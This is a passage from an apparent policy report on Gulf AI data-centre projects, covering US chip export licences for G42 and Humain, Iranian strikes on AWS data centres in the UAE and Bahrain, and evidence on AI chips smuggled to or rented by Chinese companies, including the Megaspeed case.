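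The United States first approved chips for G42 six months after the agreement, allowing up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, about a third of G42's annual share. Humain received the same limit, which was 6 percent of what it had said it would buy, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the first batch had reached the UAE and that more were on the way, but gave no number.

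If all 35,000 chips were delivered, they would use about 110 MW, a little over half of the first 200 MW at Stargate UAE. American companies can bring their own chips, and since July 2026 G42 has been able to buy chips without a licence, at least until April 2027. Humain still needs licences, so Saudi Arabia's plans depend more than the UAE's on individual decisions in Washington.

Nvidia has also become less predictable since Jensen Huang, its chief executive and the main promoter of its Gulf business, stepped down in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the Carnegie authors, told Hancock that he expected the company to honour its existing contracts but to check buyers more carefully and announce fewer new deals.

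### Who would use the capacity

The UAE's data centres together used an average of about 340 MW in 2025. A country of 10 million people is unlikely to need another gigawatt for itself soon, and much of Stargate UAE will therefore have to serve foreign users or OpenAI's own research.

In May 2025 Emirati leaders were still looking for tenants besides OpenAI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. By October G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). A year later, everything beyond the OpenAI phase was still only planned. OpenAI has already pulled back in Britain and Norway, so relying on it as the main tenant is a risk.

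Microsoft plans to spend more than $7.9 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the UAE from 2026 to 2029, which would bring its total since 2023 to $15.2 billion, according to *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article in Khaleej Times. When CSIS researchers asked Microsoft and other leading cloud and AI firms, nearly all said they would find the UAE at least as attractive as the United States if the US government kept granting licences quickly.

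Some demand is local. G42's health company, M42, has collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a national genome project, and Emirati law generally requires health data to stay in the country. In November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's models to plan production and logistics, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Together, these uses would occupy a small part of a 1 GW site.

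There are also signs of caution. A G42 executive told CSIS that the cost of meeting American security conditions was driving customers to less regulated competitors. During the war, Khazna's customers wanted to know whether it was still building. In Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), a chief technologist at Amazon Web Services says that many companies' projects have yet to produce value despite record spending on AI chips. Her company sells cloud services and advice to those companies, so it has a commercial interest in that claim.

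Emirati officials also propose filling the space with "digital embassies", in which foreign governments run their own AI systems in UAE data centres under their own laws. Interconnected doubts that this will bring in much business, because a country that believes AI is important will want the computers on its own soil. A government might still rent space while building its own data centre, but then it would leave.

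### G42's Chinese ties

G42 once owned shares in ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, and used Huawei equipment in its data centres. American officials have also criticised its links to companies that work with China's military and intelligence services. The most serious allegation dates from 2022, when American intelligence agencies learned that G42 had allegedly supplied Huawei with technology that China's military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025).

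The company says it has changed sides. It sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology firms, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. It also told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though a representative admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

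The share sales are less convincing than the hardware. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. If so, the state kept the investments. CSIS also points to a Lunate fund that holds Alibaba shares, but this is weak evidence because the fund tracks a stock index.

Other Emirati companies have kept working with China. The telecom company e& signed an agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that included work on data centres, and the same year it made a $1 billion cloud deal with Amazon. At the time, CSIS listed e& as the owner of 40 percent of Khazna. Alexander's 2026 paper lists only G42 and MGX as Khazna's owners. If that list is complete, e& no longer links Khazna to Huawei.

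China is still the UAE's largest trading partner, and Emirati officials told CSIS that they did not intend to break off the wider relationship. ChinaTalk's *Silicon Oasis* concludes that the UAE is probably still playing both sides, using American chips and Chinese expertise. A foreign AI company needs to know whether Chinese firms or staff can access its computers, and it can't learn that from the UAE's trade with China in oil or phones, or from G42's sale of its ByteDance shares.

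### Microsoft's conditions

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The Biden administration supported the deal while tightening controls on chip exports, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

The terms reportedly forbid G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. G42 must also ask Microsoft before it shares the technology with other governments or armed forces. Semafor reported in September 2024 that Microsoft's data centres with G42 used military-grade encryption and that Pentagon contractors tested them for weaknesses China could exploit.

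The surveillance clause addresses a real worry. DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati company, monitored journalists and activists until a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of the company afterwards. But the clause is part of a private contract, so it depends on Microsoft's willingness to enforce it. Microsoft can cut off its cloud services, which would hurt G42 badly. Doing so would also lose Microsoft customers and put its own investment at risk, so it has reasons to overlook a minor breach.

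The reported conditions concern Microsoft's technology. G42 is now also buying Nvidia chips directly and building for OpenAI, and the reported terms would not cover misuse of those chips. Protection against such misuse depends on G42's contracts with other companies and on American export rules.

### What visitors saw

The CSIS researchers toured a 21 MW data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. Its controls included measures from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology security catalogue, requirements from American export licences, and plans to counter break-ins and disloyal staff. G42 also showed them documents describing background checks on customers, especially those who train frontier models.

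G42 and Microsoft said the security matched that of ordinary commercial data centres in the United States. The researchers found nothing to contradict this but could not fully verify it. They also doubted whether commercial security is good enough, because it mainly protects against criminals and leaks of private data, while a state can spend years on one target and recruit insiders. They cited a RAND analysis which found that protecting model weights takes much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers currently have, in America as well as the UAE.

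The tour covered about 6 percent of the 360 MW that Khazna reportedly had at the time. The site was also one of Microsoft's, so the tour provides little evidence about data centres that G42 runs for itself or for other customers.

Visitors can see whether a building exists, whether guards check people at the door and whether the rooms they enter contain Huawei equipment. They can also ask several officials the same question and compare the answers. They cannot see who is using the chips remotely from another country, or tell whether the guards are as careful on an ordinary day.

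The Foundation for American Innovation's account comes from a December 2025 trip organised by the Middle East Institute and sponsored by the UAE embassy in Washington. The writer supports chip export controls on China and had "no illusions" about the reason for the invitation. The hosts gain more from a sceptic's approval than from a supporter's. The account is therefore good evidence of the case Emirati leaders want to make in Washington, but poor evidence of how data centres operate when visitors are not there.

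Interconnected's author took a similar trip, with the embassy paying for flights, hotels and most meals. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not say who said it. Readers therefore cannot check the claim that some Emirati organisations have told their engineers not to use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. While walking around alone, the author noticed cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision all over Dubai.

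All three accounts disclose who paid. For the CSIS paper, the UAE government covered travel for some of the delegation, RAND paid for its own staff, and CSIS funded the research and writing. The embassy suggested some of the meetings, but the researchers could refuse them. Winter-Levy co-wrote both the CSIS and Carnegie papers, so the two papers' judgements of the UAE are not independent of each other.

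Outsiders would learn more from surprise inspections than from invited tours. Patel and colleagues recommend unannounced visits to count the servers, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that verification would require little more than a count. A count would show whether chips had left the building, but only an audit of customer records could show whether a Chinese company in Shanghai was renting them remotely.

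### Gulf money in American AI companies

The UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres as part of the deal that gave it chips. MGX, which G42 and the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala set up in 2024, pledged $7 billion to OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States as one of its first four investors, according to ChinaTalk. MGX and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund also joined the group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator with 5 GW of capacity, at a valuation of $40 billion.

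G42's cloud company, Core42, rents and runs chips in the United States. It is expanding a site in New York State from 18 MW to 60 MW. That is small compared with the Abu Dhabi plans, but the chips in New York don't need an export licence and are out of Iran's reach.

MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and companies linked to Mubadala also own shares in Anthropic, though how much they own is unclear. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 names no Gulf investor, because none holds the 5 percent that would require disclosure. Investors expect a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, so a Gulf fund could own $70 billion in shares without appearing in the filing.

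A stake that size would earn its owner a lot of money but would not by itself give control over the company or access to its model weights. It could still influence where the company builds. MGX has helped finance OpenAI, which is the main tenant of the campus that MGX's co-founder G42 is building. OpenAI's choice of Abu Dhabi is therefore weaker evidence that the site makes commercial sense than the same choice by a company without Emirati shareholders would be.

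Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the approval of chips for the UAE. Before the November 2026 elections, they promised to investigate if they won control of Congress. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he did not expect a Democratic House to reverse AI co-operation with the Gulf, because American cloud companies already have too much invested there.

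## Damage reports: data centres hit in the war with Iran

The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened data centres in Bahrain in 2019 and in the UAE in 2022, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Iran struck in both countries in the first days of the war. The fullest account of the damage is AWS's public service log (AWS, 2026), which gives times and repair estimates but no addresses or count of customers who lost data.

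| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Objects hit a data centre in the UAE and start a fire | AWS's log |
| 2 March | A second part of the UAE network fails, and a first part in Bahrain | AWS's log |
| April | Bahrain loses a second part and goes offline | AWS's statement of September |
| July | Missiles hit two Amazon sites in Bahrain | Iranian claim and satellite images |
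| 15 September | Amazon gives up on recovering some of the data | AWS's log |

### From March to September

The first strike came at about 4:30 p.m. UAE time. AWS described the problem as a local power failure for the next five hours, and took about a day and a half to confirm that drones were responsible. It began investigating the second UAE failure and the first in Bahrain three minutes apart. Fortune (2026) reported that drones had hit two sites in the UAE directly and that one had landed near a site in Bahrain.

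Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and said the reason was Amazon's support for the American military, Haranas reports. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the same reasoning would apply to their data centres.

AWS dates the second loss in Bahrain to April, but the trouble seems to have started earlier. MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases on AWS machines, warned on 26 March that databases in Bahrain might not work normally. By 1 April they had stopped working altogether, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

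The July strike is the least certain, because AWS's log has no entry for that month. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports that a Revolutionary Guards spokesman said missiles had hit "a major information-processing asset of the enemy", and that satellite images then showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain. AWS's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so the missiles interrupted no service. They may have destroyed equipment from which AWS still hoped to recover data, but AWS has not said so.

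On 1 March AWS expected to restore power within hours. On 2 March it expected repairs to take at least a day, and on 30 April it expected them to take several months. In September it wrote off all data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three parts of its UAE network. It also listed the third part as affected, without explaining what had changed since March, when it had described that part as working normally.

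Outage records can understate how long the disruption lasted. *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page from the cloud outage tracker Pingoru, lists the drone damage as resolved on 21 April, after 49 days. MongoDB marked its own incident as resolved on 3 September to tidy its status page, but said the problem was still going on.

### How cloud redundancy works, and why it failed

AWS divides its network into regions, such as the UAE or Bahrain. Tom's Hardware explains that each region has several Availability Zones, which are physically separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. A customer can keep everything in one zone, spread it over several, or pay more to keep another copy in a different region.

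Amazon's main storage service, S3, spreads data so that it can survive the complete loss of one zone. When the first UAE zone lost power on 1 March, S3 carried on normally. When the second zone failed about seventeen hours later, customers had great difficulty saving or retrieving data. They also could not start new servers anywhere in the region, because some of the software that ran the intact zone depended on the other two.

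The multi-zone design works well against accidents. If each zone has a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster in any year, and the disasters are independent, the chance that at least two of three zones suffer one in the same year is about three in a million. Deliberate attacks are not independent, because an enemy with a reason to hit one zone usually has the same reason to hit the next. AWS conceded in September that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what it had designed its multi-zone services to survive.

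Putting the zones further apart would help only a little, because they have to be within about 100 km of each other to copy data quickly, and a drone that can cross the Gulf can reach all of them.

### Who kept their data

Customers with a copy of their database in another region fared best. On 2 March, MongoDB told them and customers with copies in undamaged zones to expect little or no disruption. Customers with databases only in the UAE could lose access completely. Backups in the same region did not help, because the strikes had disrupted them too.

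AWS customers in Bahrain had about a month to leave before the region went offline. AWS urged them from the start to copy their data elsewhere, and most did. Once the region was offline, MongoDB's remaining customers there could not run their databases, move them or restore them from backups.

The permanent loss in the UAE is smaller. It covers data that customers kept only in the first zone to fail, and AWS is still trying to recover the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. The outages also affected some banks, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

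### Easy to find and easy to disable

A large data centre is hard to hide. Iran can find one on satellite images, as Epoch AI does, or in developers' press releases. Cooling also makes a site easier to identify. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a 100 MW data centre must remove about 100 MW of heat, usually with rows of large fans and chillers on the roof or beside the building.

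An attack can shut down a data centre without hitting its chips. At the first UAE site, the fire service cut both the mains supply and the backup generators while it fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power. Water used to fight fires caused further damage at some sites, and a near miss put a data centre in Bahrain out of action.

AWS said that repairs involved the buildings, the cooling and the power systems. Chips overheat within minutes without cooling, so they have to shut down even if they are undamaged. Transformers and generators often stand outside, where a blast can reach them, and a large transformer can take years to replace. A Gulf site that lost its transformers could therefore be unable to run billions of dollars' worth of working chips, unless its owner had spares or the government found some.

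### Dispersal, tunnels and blast walls

Reuters reports that Emirati planners are considering spreading the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites, putting parts of them underground and making buildings blast-resistant.

Dispersal limits what one successful strike can destroy. If the remaining 4 GW were split among forty 100 MW sites, losing two would remove 5 percent of that capacity. But AWS had spread its UAE data centres over three zones, and Iran disabled two of the zones within a day. Dispersal therefore helps only if there are more sites than the attacker can hit. Each of the forty sites would also need its own grid connection, and air defences would have to cover a wider area.

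Scattering the buildings would also make them harder to link for frontier training. The campus would be better suited to inference, which would fit the plan to serve customers across South Asia and Africa.

Underground halls would protect the chips, but cooling and power would still depend on connections to the surface. Unless the builders also protected the cooling equipment and transformers, an attack like the one in March could still shut down the site, though the chips would probably survive.

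Perimeter walls, server protection and similar measures add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data centre, according to an estimate that Integrated Security Systems gave Fattah and colleagues. The company sells blast-proof panels, so it has an interest in making protection look affordable. It is also unclear whether the percentage applies to the whole site or only to the building.

If the 5 to 7 percent applies to the full cost of a 100 MW site, about $6 billion in the Carnegie model, hardening would cost $300 million to $420 million. That could use up the UAE site's whole peacetime lead over the American one, which is worth about $350 million, though it is only about as much as one year of war insurance at April's prices. If the percentage applies only to the roughly $1.2 billion spent on things other than computing equipment, hardening would cost $60 million to $84 million, less than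 a quarter of the lead.

Walls and panels protect better against drones and flying debris than against a direct missile hit, and Iran says it used missiles in July. Only air defence can stop missiles, and the host government pays for it.

So far the strikes have made companies more careful but have not driven them out. Khazna told Fattah and colleagues that customer demand had not slowed. Amazon has agreed to provide up to 50 MW in a Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028, a small commitment for a company that plans to spend $220 billion this year. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data-centre operators in the region, said local investors were undeterred but some foreign ones preferred to wait.

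### Iran's threats

The Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which shares two authors with the Carnegie model. On 12 October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, widened the threat. He told the state broadcaster that if the United States attacked again, Iran would target American technology across the region, including data centres and AI sites, according to Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). Two days later Press TV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) added undersea cables to the list of threatened targets.

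Rezaei repeated the threat to CNN in an interview published on 29 November. "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," he said (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He predicted a crisis worse than the one in 1929, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran threatens US data centers in Middle East*.

Iran has shown that it can hit data centres, so the threat to the buildings is credible, but the economic forecast is much less so. The Middle East has only about 1 GW of data-centre capacity, and Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out that Rezaei offered no evidence for destruction on that scale. Experts who spoke to CNN also doubted it, and the Gulf states would probably suffer more than the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026). Markets could still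 fall sharply if investors took an attack as a sign that AI spending would soon slow.

The threat gives Iran some leverage even if Iran never carries it out. Gulf officials had hoped that American investment would give Washington a reason to defend them, but that investment also gives Iran more American property to threaten. A completed 5 GW campus would be a far bigger target than anything Iran hit in March.

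### The ceasefire in early December 2026

The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum of understanding in June. The memorandum soon fell apart over the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports that the April ceasefire halted the fighting, but it had collapsed by the time the July missiles hit Bahrain. Iran and the United States exchanged strikes again around the start of September.

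Diplomacy picked up in November. JD Vance, the American vice-president, was pushing for a new ceasefire (Open Magazine, *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire*). Trump called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

By 4 December mediation had almost stalled, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said he was open to new talks, but Iran wants compensation and a guarantee against further attacks. The United States is still blockading Iranian ports, and ships in the strait are still hitting mines. Yemen's Houthi forces are attacking Saudi Arabia, where Amazon, Microsoft and Humain have plans. Developers choosing a Gulf site now would be doing so without a working ceasefire.

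### What the strikes mean for other hosts

Iran hit ordinary cloud data centres, none of which held a large AI cluster. AWS's list of disrupted services in the UAE includes Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, so some inference probably stopped. Stargate UAE was still under construction. How a 200 MW hall full of AI chips would cope with a strike is unknown. Its cooling would be harder to replace than an ordinary cloud site's, but its owners and the UAE might defend it better.

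Hosts far from Iran face other kinds of attack, such as the cutting of undersea cables. In November 2024 two telecom cables in the Baltic Sea, one between Finland and Germany, broke within two days, and European officials suspected sabotage. In 2025 a Taiwanese court jailed the Chinese captain of a ship that had cut a cable off Taiwan. A cut cable slows or isolates a data centre but leaves its chips and data intact, and traffic can often take another route.

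Saboteurs could do more harm by attacking a substation or transformer yard, but they would find it much harder than Iran did to disable several zones in a day. Spreading data across zones should therefore protect a customer in Finland better than one in the UAE. Israel's risk is closer to the Gulf's.

### What can move after a strike

Training is fairly easy to protect. Developers regularly save copies of the half-trained model, called checkpoints, and can restart from the latest one. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and the full checkpoint is several times larger. Sending 10 terabytes abroad over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, so a developer that did this every few hours would lose less than a day's work in a strike.

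The developer would still need somewhere to restart training. Few companies have 100,000 spare chips, and a cloud provider may have promised its chips to other customers. After the first strike, AWS warned of longer waits even for ordinary servers in the UAE's remaining zones. A developer that lost its only large cluster could fall months behind even if it kept the whole model. Training in the Gulf is much safer for a company that also has big clusters elsewhere, as OpenAI and Microsoft do.

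A public chatbot can move more easily because its developer usually has copies of the model in several regions and can send requests to another region if it has spare capacity.

Local services are the hardest to move. A bank's records change every minute, and its systems connect to payment networks and other companies nearby. The law may also forbid moving abroad, the safest solution. AWS advised customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia, as far as data-residency rules allowed, but an Emirati hospital generally has to keep its health data in the UAE. It can use another cloud company's data centre there, though that would be within range of the same drones.

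Governments could allow encrypted copies of data to be kept abroad, perhaps in a "digital embassy" like those Emirati officials want to offer other countries. They would have to allow this in advance, because MongoDB's customers in Bahrain could not move their data after the cloud region there failed.

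## Trade data and investigations: hosted chips that end up serving China

The strikes on Amazon's sites took computing power away from its customers. Exporting governments also worry that a rival could use chips hosted abroad. For the United States that rival is China, and most of the evidence comes from Southeast Asia.

### Three routes, and when each was lawful

Chips sent abroad can end up serving China in three ways. A buyer can ship them on to China (diversion). A Chinese company can rent them from a local operator and use them over a network (remote access), or it can own the foreign data centre that houses them.

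Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the best American chips to China, so diverting them there breaks US law. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for Chinese buyers, and Washington later restricted several of those too. In April 2025, for example, it began to require a licence for the H20, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats that requirement as a ban that lasted until July. Chinese law does not forbid selling restricted chips inside China, so dealers there can offer them fairly openly.

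The law on renting was much less clear. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether selling that entity computing time counted, as The National Law Review (2026) explains. Companies assumed that renting was allowed, and in May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still described such contracts as neither clandestine nor illicit. In November 2026 BIS restricted large rentals and claimed that the 2023 rule had always covered them when a Chinese company was a data centre's main user.

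A Chinese company can own a data centre in Malaysia, but since October 2023 it has needed a US licence to install the most advanced American chips there. It can instead use weaker or Chinese-made chips, or lease the space to a tenant that brings its own. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Chinese cloud companies also plan sites in the Middle East and Latin America, according to Goldman Sachs.

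The United States permanently loses control of smuggled chips, but Nvidia will not service them, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* casts doubt on how usable they are in large clusters. Rented chips come with a working data centre and engineers to run it. The United States can press the operator to cut off a Chinese customer, but by then the customer may have trained its model and copied the weights to China.

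### What the import figures show

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips after the controls on China tightened. The best-known figures are for Malaysia, which imported $6.45 billion of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). It imported $4.88 billion in all of 2024, so its monthly average roughly quadrupled. The numbers come from Taiwanese government data that an anonymous analyst posted on X.

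Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, paid about $34,000 per chip for its Nvidia hardware. At that price, Malaysia's imports in those four months would be about 190,000 chips, which would need about 380 MW at Stargate Abilene's ratio of chips to power. But the average power use of all Malaysia's data centres rose by only 305 MW between 2024 and 2025. Many of the chips must therefore have sat unused for months until a hall was finished, or left the country.

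Chips can leave Malaysia without being smuggled, because the country also builds servers. The American manufacturer Super Micro opened production lines in Johor at the end of 2024 that can build up to 5,000 server racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). If one rack in ten held 72 AI chips, those lines would use 36,000 chips a month at full capacity, three-quarters of the number Malaysia imported in an average month in early 2025. Some of the finished racks presumably went to American data centres.

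Buyers may also have been stocking up before American controls due to start on 15 May 2025, a possibility raised in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware (2025). Customs codes do not separate AI servers from cheap laptops, according to the same article. Reported totals also differ, with TrendForce putting Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion and Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) putting them at $1.87 billion.

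Customs data miss some of the main ways that AI chips end up serving China. Servers that a smuggler declares as ordinary computer parts don't appear in the figures for AI chips, and a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor moves nothing across a border. The import figures are a good reason to look at Malaysia more closely, but investigators cannot use them to work out how many chips were diverted.

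### How many chips were smuggled

Estimates of chip smuggling usually use H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' processing speed. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips totalling 660,000 H100e had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of all the compute in China.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China. The first added up the alleged cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced that total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells and added an allowance for chips that never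 pass through a dealer, which gave a median of 700,000 H100e.

The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, within a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Undetected smuggling would be a quarter as large as the known cases if the share were 80 percent, and nine times as large if it were 10 percent. Two of the known cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, and no court has ruled on either.

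ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its agreement with Epoch AI's estimate is less reassuring because both draw on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting dealers. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) put the 2024 figure between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips.

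### How much Chinese companies rent

Epoch AI's total leaves out rented chips. ChinaTalk estimated those separately by adding up the clusters abroad that Chinese companies are known or reported to use. It gave each cluster a range of possible sizes and applied a multiplier to account for clusters nobody has found. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance.

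King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper limit instead. She started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, subtracted chips that are not for rent and those that American AI developers already use, and arrived at about 9 million. That is everything Chinese customers could in theory rent, so it is a poor guide to how much they do rent. She thinks the true figure is probably near her lower limit, which she based on deals reported in the press.

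| Estimate, to the end of 2025 or early 2026 | Middle figure (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Smuggled into China, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad, ChinaTalk | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Rented abroad, King | Probably near the lower limit | 670,000 to 9 million |

The ranges overlap, but renting has probably given Chinese companies more compute than smuggling has. By ChinaTalk's count, renting accounts for more than a third of the 2.8 million H100e available to China from all sources. A second ChinaTalk article also reached 2.8 million by working backwards from what Chinese models need, though it acknowledges that this involved a lot of guesswork.

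ByteDance planned to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth $2.5 billion, in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*. Aolani was running only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, so a deal of this size would leave it dependent on one customer and poorly placed to refuse that customer's demands.

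Distance from the user hardly matters for training, so ChinaTalk is unconvincing when it suggests that Chinese companies cannot do large-scale training on rented chips because the data centres are too far away. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training their newest language models in Southeast Asia. The shift began after Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, according to TechSpot.

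### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began as the foreign arm of a Chinese video-game company, took its present name in March 2023 and then became one of Southeast Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia hardware. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 chips for $4.6 billion, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The gap of 50,000 chips is the most specific evidence of diversion, but it could have an innocent explanation, such as chips in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

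| Allegation | Who makes it | Reply | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed sent chips on to China | News investigations; US authorities suspect it | Megaspeed says it obeys US export law | A US criminal investigation is open |
| Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran chips in Johor for Alibaba | The New York Times | The data centre's owner, YTL, denies helping to transfer chips to Chinese customers | An Alibaba company lent Speedmatrix money |
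| Alice Huang, its former head, played down her role | Singapore's police | Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 | Police warned her, but found too little evidence of a crime |
| She spied for China | Unnamed American and other officials | China calls this groundless | The US attorney general said in November that his department had reached no conclusion |

Press accounts often conflate the accusation that Speedmatrix rented chips to Alibaba with the accusation that it shipped them to China. Many operators in the region believed that renting was lawful, but shipping the chips to China would have broken American law under any interpretation. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises the original 2025 New York Times investigation as alleging one or the other.

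Alibaba's loan also shows how little a company register can reveal about control. In 2024 its Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lent money to Speedmatrix, which reportedly pledged its whole business as security (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). If Speedmatrix had defaulted, a Chinese company could have had a claim on a business with $2.1 billion of assets. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

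American officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 they visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Speedmatrix still received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed.

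The best physical evidence comes from Shanghai. In January 2025 a subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng, a company Alice Huang founded, pledged 193 servers there as security for a loan, according to Bloomberg findings reposted in Freedom Bunker's *Mapping Alleged Chinese Spy Network Behind Banned Nvidia Chip Flows To China* (2026). Bloomberg traced 22 of them to Aperia, another Singaporean cloud company. These held H800 chips, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023, so the chips alone do not prove smuggling. Another 52 servers held H100s or H200s, which needed a US licence.

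But the filings do not record how the chips got to Shanghai, and Alice Huang had given up her shares in Shanghai Longteng in 2017. The servers therefore show that restricted chips reached China, but not that Megaspeed sent them. Aperia denies wrongdoing. Its chief executive has pleaded not guilty in Singapore to defrauding server suppliers.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a US licence for American goods and rarely get one. Listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime, as Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out.

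The Megaspeed listing may not change much either. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that the Commerce Department left out a designation that would have extended the listing to chips made in Taiwan. But other rules already cover the most advanced Taiwanese-made chips worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

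### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

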